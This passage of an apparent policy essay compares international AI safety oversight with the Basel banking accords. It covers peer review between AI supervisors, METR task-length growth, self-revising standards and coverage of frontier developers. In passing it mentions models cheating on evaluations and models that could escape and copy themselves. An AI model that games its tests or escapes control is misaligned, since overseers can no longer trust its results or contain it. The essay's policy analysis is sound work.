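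The first two steps would not reveal any secrets, but they would be politically awkward because the United States would have to agree to a list that included powers CAISI does not have. The third is harder because an incident file may describe security holes that nobody has fixed, and a supervisor who obtained the file under a voluntary agreement may have no right to show it to foreigners. The fourth would require access to unreleased models and secret test questions.

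AI supervisors can test released foreign models without asking the governments of the countries that produced them. British officials, for example, can use an American model through its public service or download a Chinese one. Bank supervisors had no similar way to inspect the loan book of a bank in New York. But officials cannot test models this way if companies use them only internally, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a company's own tests.

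Rivalry would probably stop the review between the United States and China before secrecy did, because each would suspect the other's reviewers of looking for technical secrets or weaknesses to exploit. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring to be very difficult across major geopolitical divides, but thought the major powers could still share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. The two countries might accept reviewers from a third country who read the files on site and took no copies. Those reviewers could then report whether China's supervisor investigates incidents, without revealing how capable the next Chinese model is.

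Such a review would resemble the bank disclosures on which Mehta models his incident reports. Those reports standardise what developers must disclose without requiring trade secrets. A government could still prepare a flattering file, as it can for the IMF, or ignore a bad grade. Bank supervisors had a practical reason to care about their colleagues' opinion, because they needed each other's consent and information whenever a bank opened an office abroad. AI institutes have no comparable dealings with one another, and a poor grade would have no consequences until they did. For example, each institute could accept another's tests so that developers need not repeat them, but only after a satisfactory review.

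### Eighteen months in banking and in AI

The Basel Committee's members took 18 months to get from the American–British proposal to the 1988 accord, and banks then had more than four years to comply. AI could change a great deal in that time. One way to estimate the change is METR's measure of the longest tasks that a model completes half the time:

growth in task length = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

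If task length doubles every four months, 18 months bring 4.5 doublings, or about 23-fold growth. A committee that began its work when models could manage one-hour tasks would finish when they could manage tasks of almost three working days. METR first estimated the doubling time at about seven months, in 2025, and later readings have been nearer four. The result depends heavily on this number:

| Months per doubling | Growth in 18 months (proposal to accord) | Growth in 6 years (proposal to deadline) |
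|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23-fold | 260,000-fold |
| 7 | 6-fold | 1,200-fold |
| 12 | 3-fold | 64-fold |

The figure of 260,000 is not a forecast. One hour multiplied by that number is about 130 years of full-time work, and no one could build a test with tasks that long. The measure has weaknesses over shorter periods too. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time may still be too unreliable for many uses, including harmful ones. The method of scoring cheating alone changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 23, equivalent to about 18 months of growth at a rate of doubling every four months. Danger also may not rise in proportion to how long a model can work.

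Eighteen months may be too optimistic for AI. The committee's members had known each other for 12 years by 1987 and already agreed on much of the method. The safety institutes took about 20 months to go from their first joint test to their first guidance, a period that would allow five doublings, or 32-fold growth. Peer review is slower still. The Basel Committee took from 2018 to 2025 to review how all its members had applied two standards, one on stable funding and one on large exposures to a single borrower.

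Companies have moved much faster. METR's staff were inside Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei's promise, and OpenAI announced its narrower programme about nine weeks after Altman's. The companies could act quickly and set most of the terms because they needed only the evaluators' consent.

Some requirements become outdated faster than others. A threshold for dangerous capabilities may be obsolete within a year, but duties to report incidents within days and to protect a model's files from theft should remain useful however capable models become. A committee that works slowly could start with those duties.

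### Standards that adjust automatically

A standard could also contain a rule for its own revision. Basel III does something similar with its countercyclical buffer, which supervisors set using the growth of credit relative to GDP as a guide. Mehta proposes an equivalent for AI, the Capability Surge Index. It would track how quickly the combined exposure of the most important developers was rising, along with their results on standard tests. When the index rose, the authority in charge would have to respond publicly, though it could decide how much to tighten controls.

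He would measure change over weeks or a few quarters, rather than the several years usual in banking. If a model crossed a danger level declared in advance, the authority could tighten controls immediately. He also wants a review of what developers must report at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new kinds of risk.

A simpler version might require a new outside assessment each time the best model's task length doubled, and at least once a year. Developers would need three assessments a year if task length doubled every four months, but only one if progress slowed to a doubling every 18 months. The members would not have to meet to change the schedule.

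An automatic rule only works if the members trust the number behind it. With a measure as uncertain as METR's latest, a developer could argue for years about whether a doubling had occurred. Developers also supply much of the evidence and could hold back their best results. The rule can change how often a test takes place but not what it tests, so a standard written for chemistry questions would not start to cover agents that break into other companies.

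Governments may also dislike the idea, because a country that insists on writing each Basel standard into its own rules is unlikely to let an index change its law. It might accept letting specialists update the list of tests every few months if governments still agreed on powers and duties by consensus. If each update took effect unless a member objected within 30 days, members that were slow to respond would no longer delay the others.

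### How many countries a standard has to cover

Even a fast standard would leave out most countries at first. How much this matters depends on the kind of risk. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) imagines an island where each citizen maintains the sea wall on his own land. The lowest stretch of wall determines whether the island floods, so the others gain nothing by building higher. With many other risks, everyone's contributions add up:

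- total effort: protection = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ
- weakest link: protection = the smallest of e₁, e₂, …, eₙ

Here each *e* is one country's effort. If three countries make efforts of 9, 9 and 1, protection is 19 in the first case and 1 in the second. Scott Barrett applies the distinction to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Every country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions helps somewhat. Smallpox, by contrast, could have returned from any country where it was still spreading, so eradication had to succeed everywhere.

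Bank safety depends mostly on countries' combined effort. A country that makes its banks hold more capital protects its depositors whatever others do. The Herstatt failure showed that one careless supervisor can still hurt everyone, but the payments system recovered and the losses were limited. Some AI risks also depend on combined effort. Online fraud grows with the number of badly protected models, so each additional country that applies a standard reduces it. But a single careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster with a model that could help someone start a pandemic, or one that could escape and copy itself.

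A small founding group could do a lot against both kinds of risk at first, because the United States and China host nearly all frontier development. Suppose there are five frontier developers. Each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, which the standard reduces to 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risk depends on coverage:

| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
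|---|---|
| No developer follows the standard | 9.6% |
| Four of the five follow it | 2.8% |
| All five follow it | 1.0% |
| All five follow it, but 20 later developers reach the same capability without it | 34% |

The first three rows support starting with a small group. Two governments could cut the risk from 9.6% to 1.0% without persuading anyone else, but only if both took part, since a single uncovered developer nearly triples the remaining risk.

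The last row shows the main difficulty. Ho and colleagues warned that better algorithms and hardware could eventually put systems capable of significant harm within reach of a large number of actors. In banking, cheaper computers don't make a small country's savings bank as important as the largest American banks within a few years, so the committee's members could cover most of the world's banking for decades. An AI standard that covered every leading developer could still protect less each year, as more developers outside it became able to build dangerous systems.

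The example probably overstates the danger from latecomers. It assumes that the world is no better prepared when they arrive. By then, the leading developers would have had time to find out what such models can do, software companies could have repaired the weaknesses that the models exploit, and governments could have improved their defences against pandemics. New dangers also tend to appear first in the most capable models, where the standard would apply, so a small group could give everyone else time to prepare.

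How much time the founding group would have is uncertain. Openly released models have recently been only a few months behind the best closed ones. A few months may be enough to repair software but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Basel I had up to 17 years to reach more than 120 countries. An AI standard that spread at that pace would reach most of them long after the capability it was meant to control. The founding group would therefore have to bring in new countries much faster than the Basel Committee did, or slow the spread of dangerous capabilities by protecting model files from theft and controlling who can do very large training runs.
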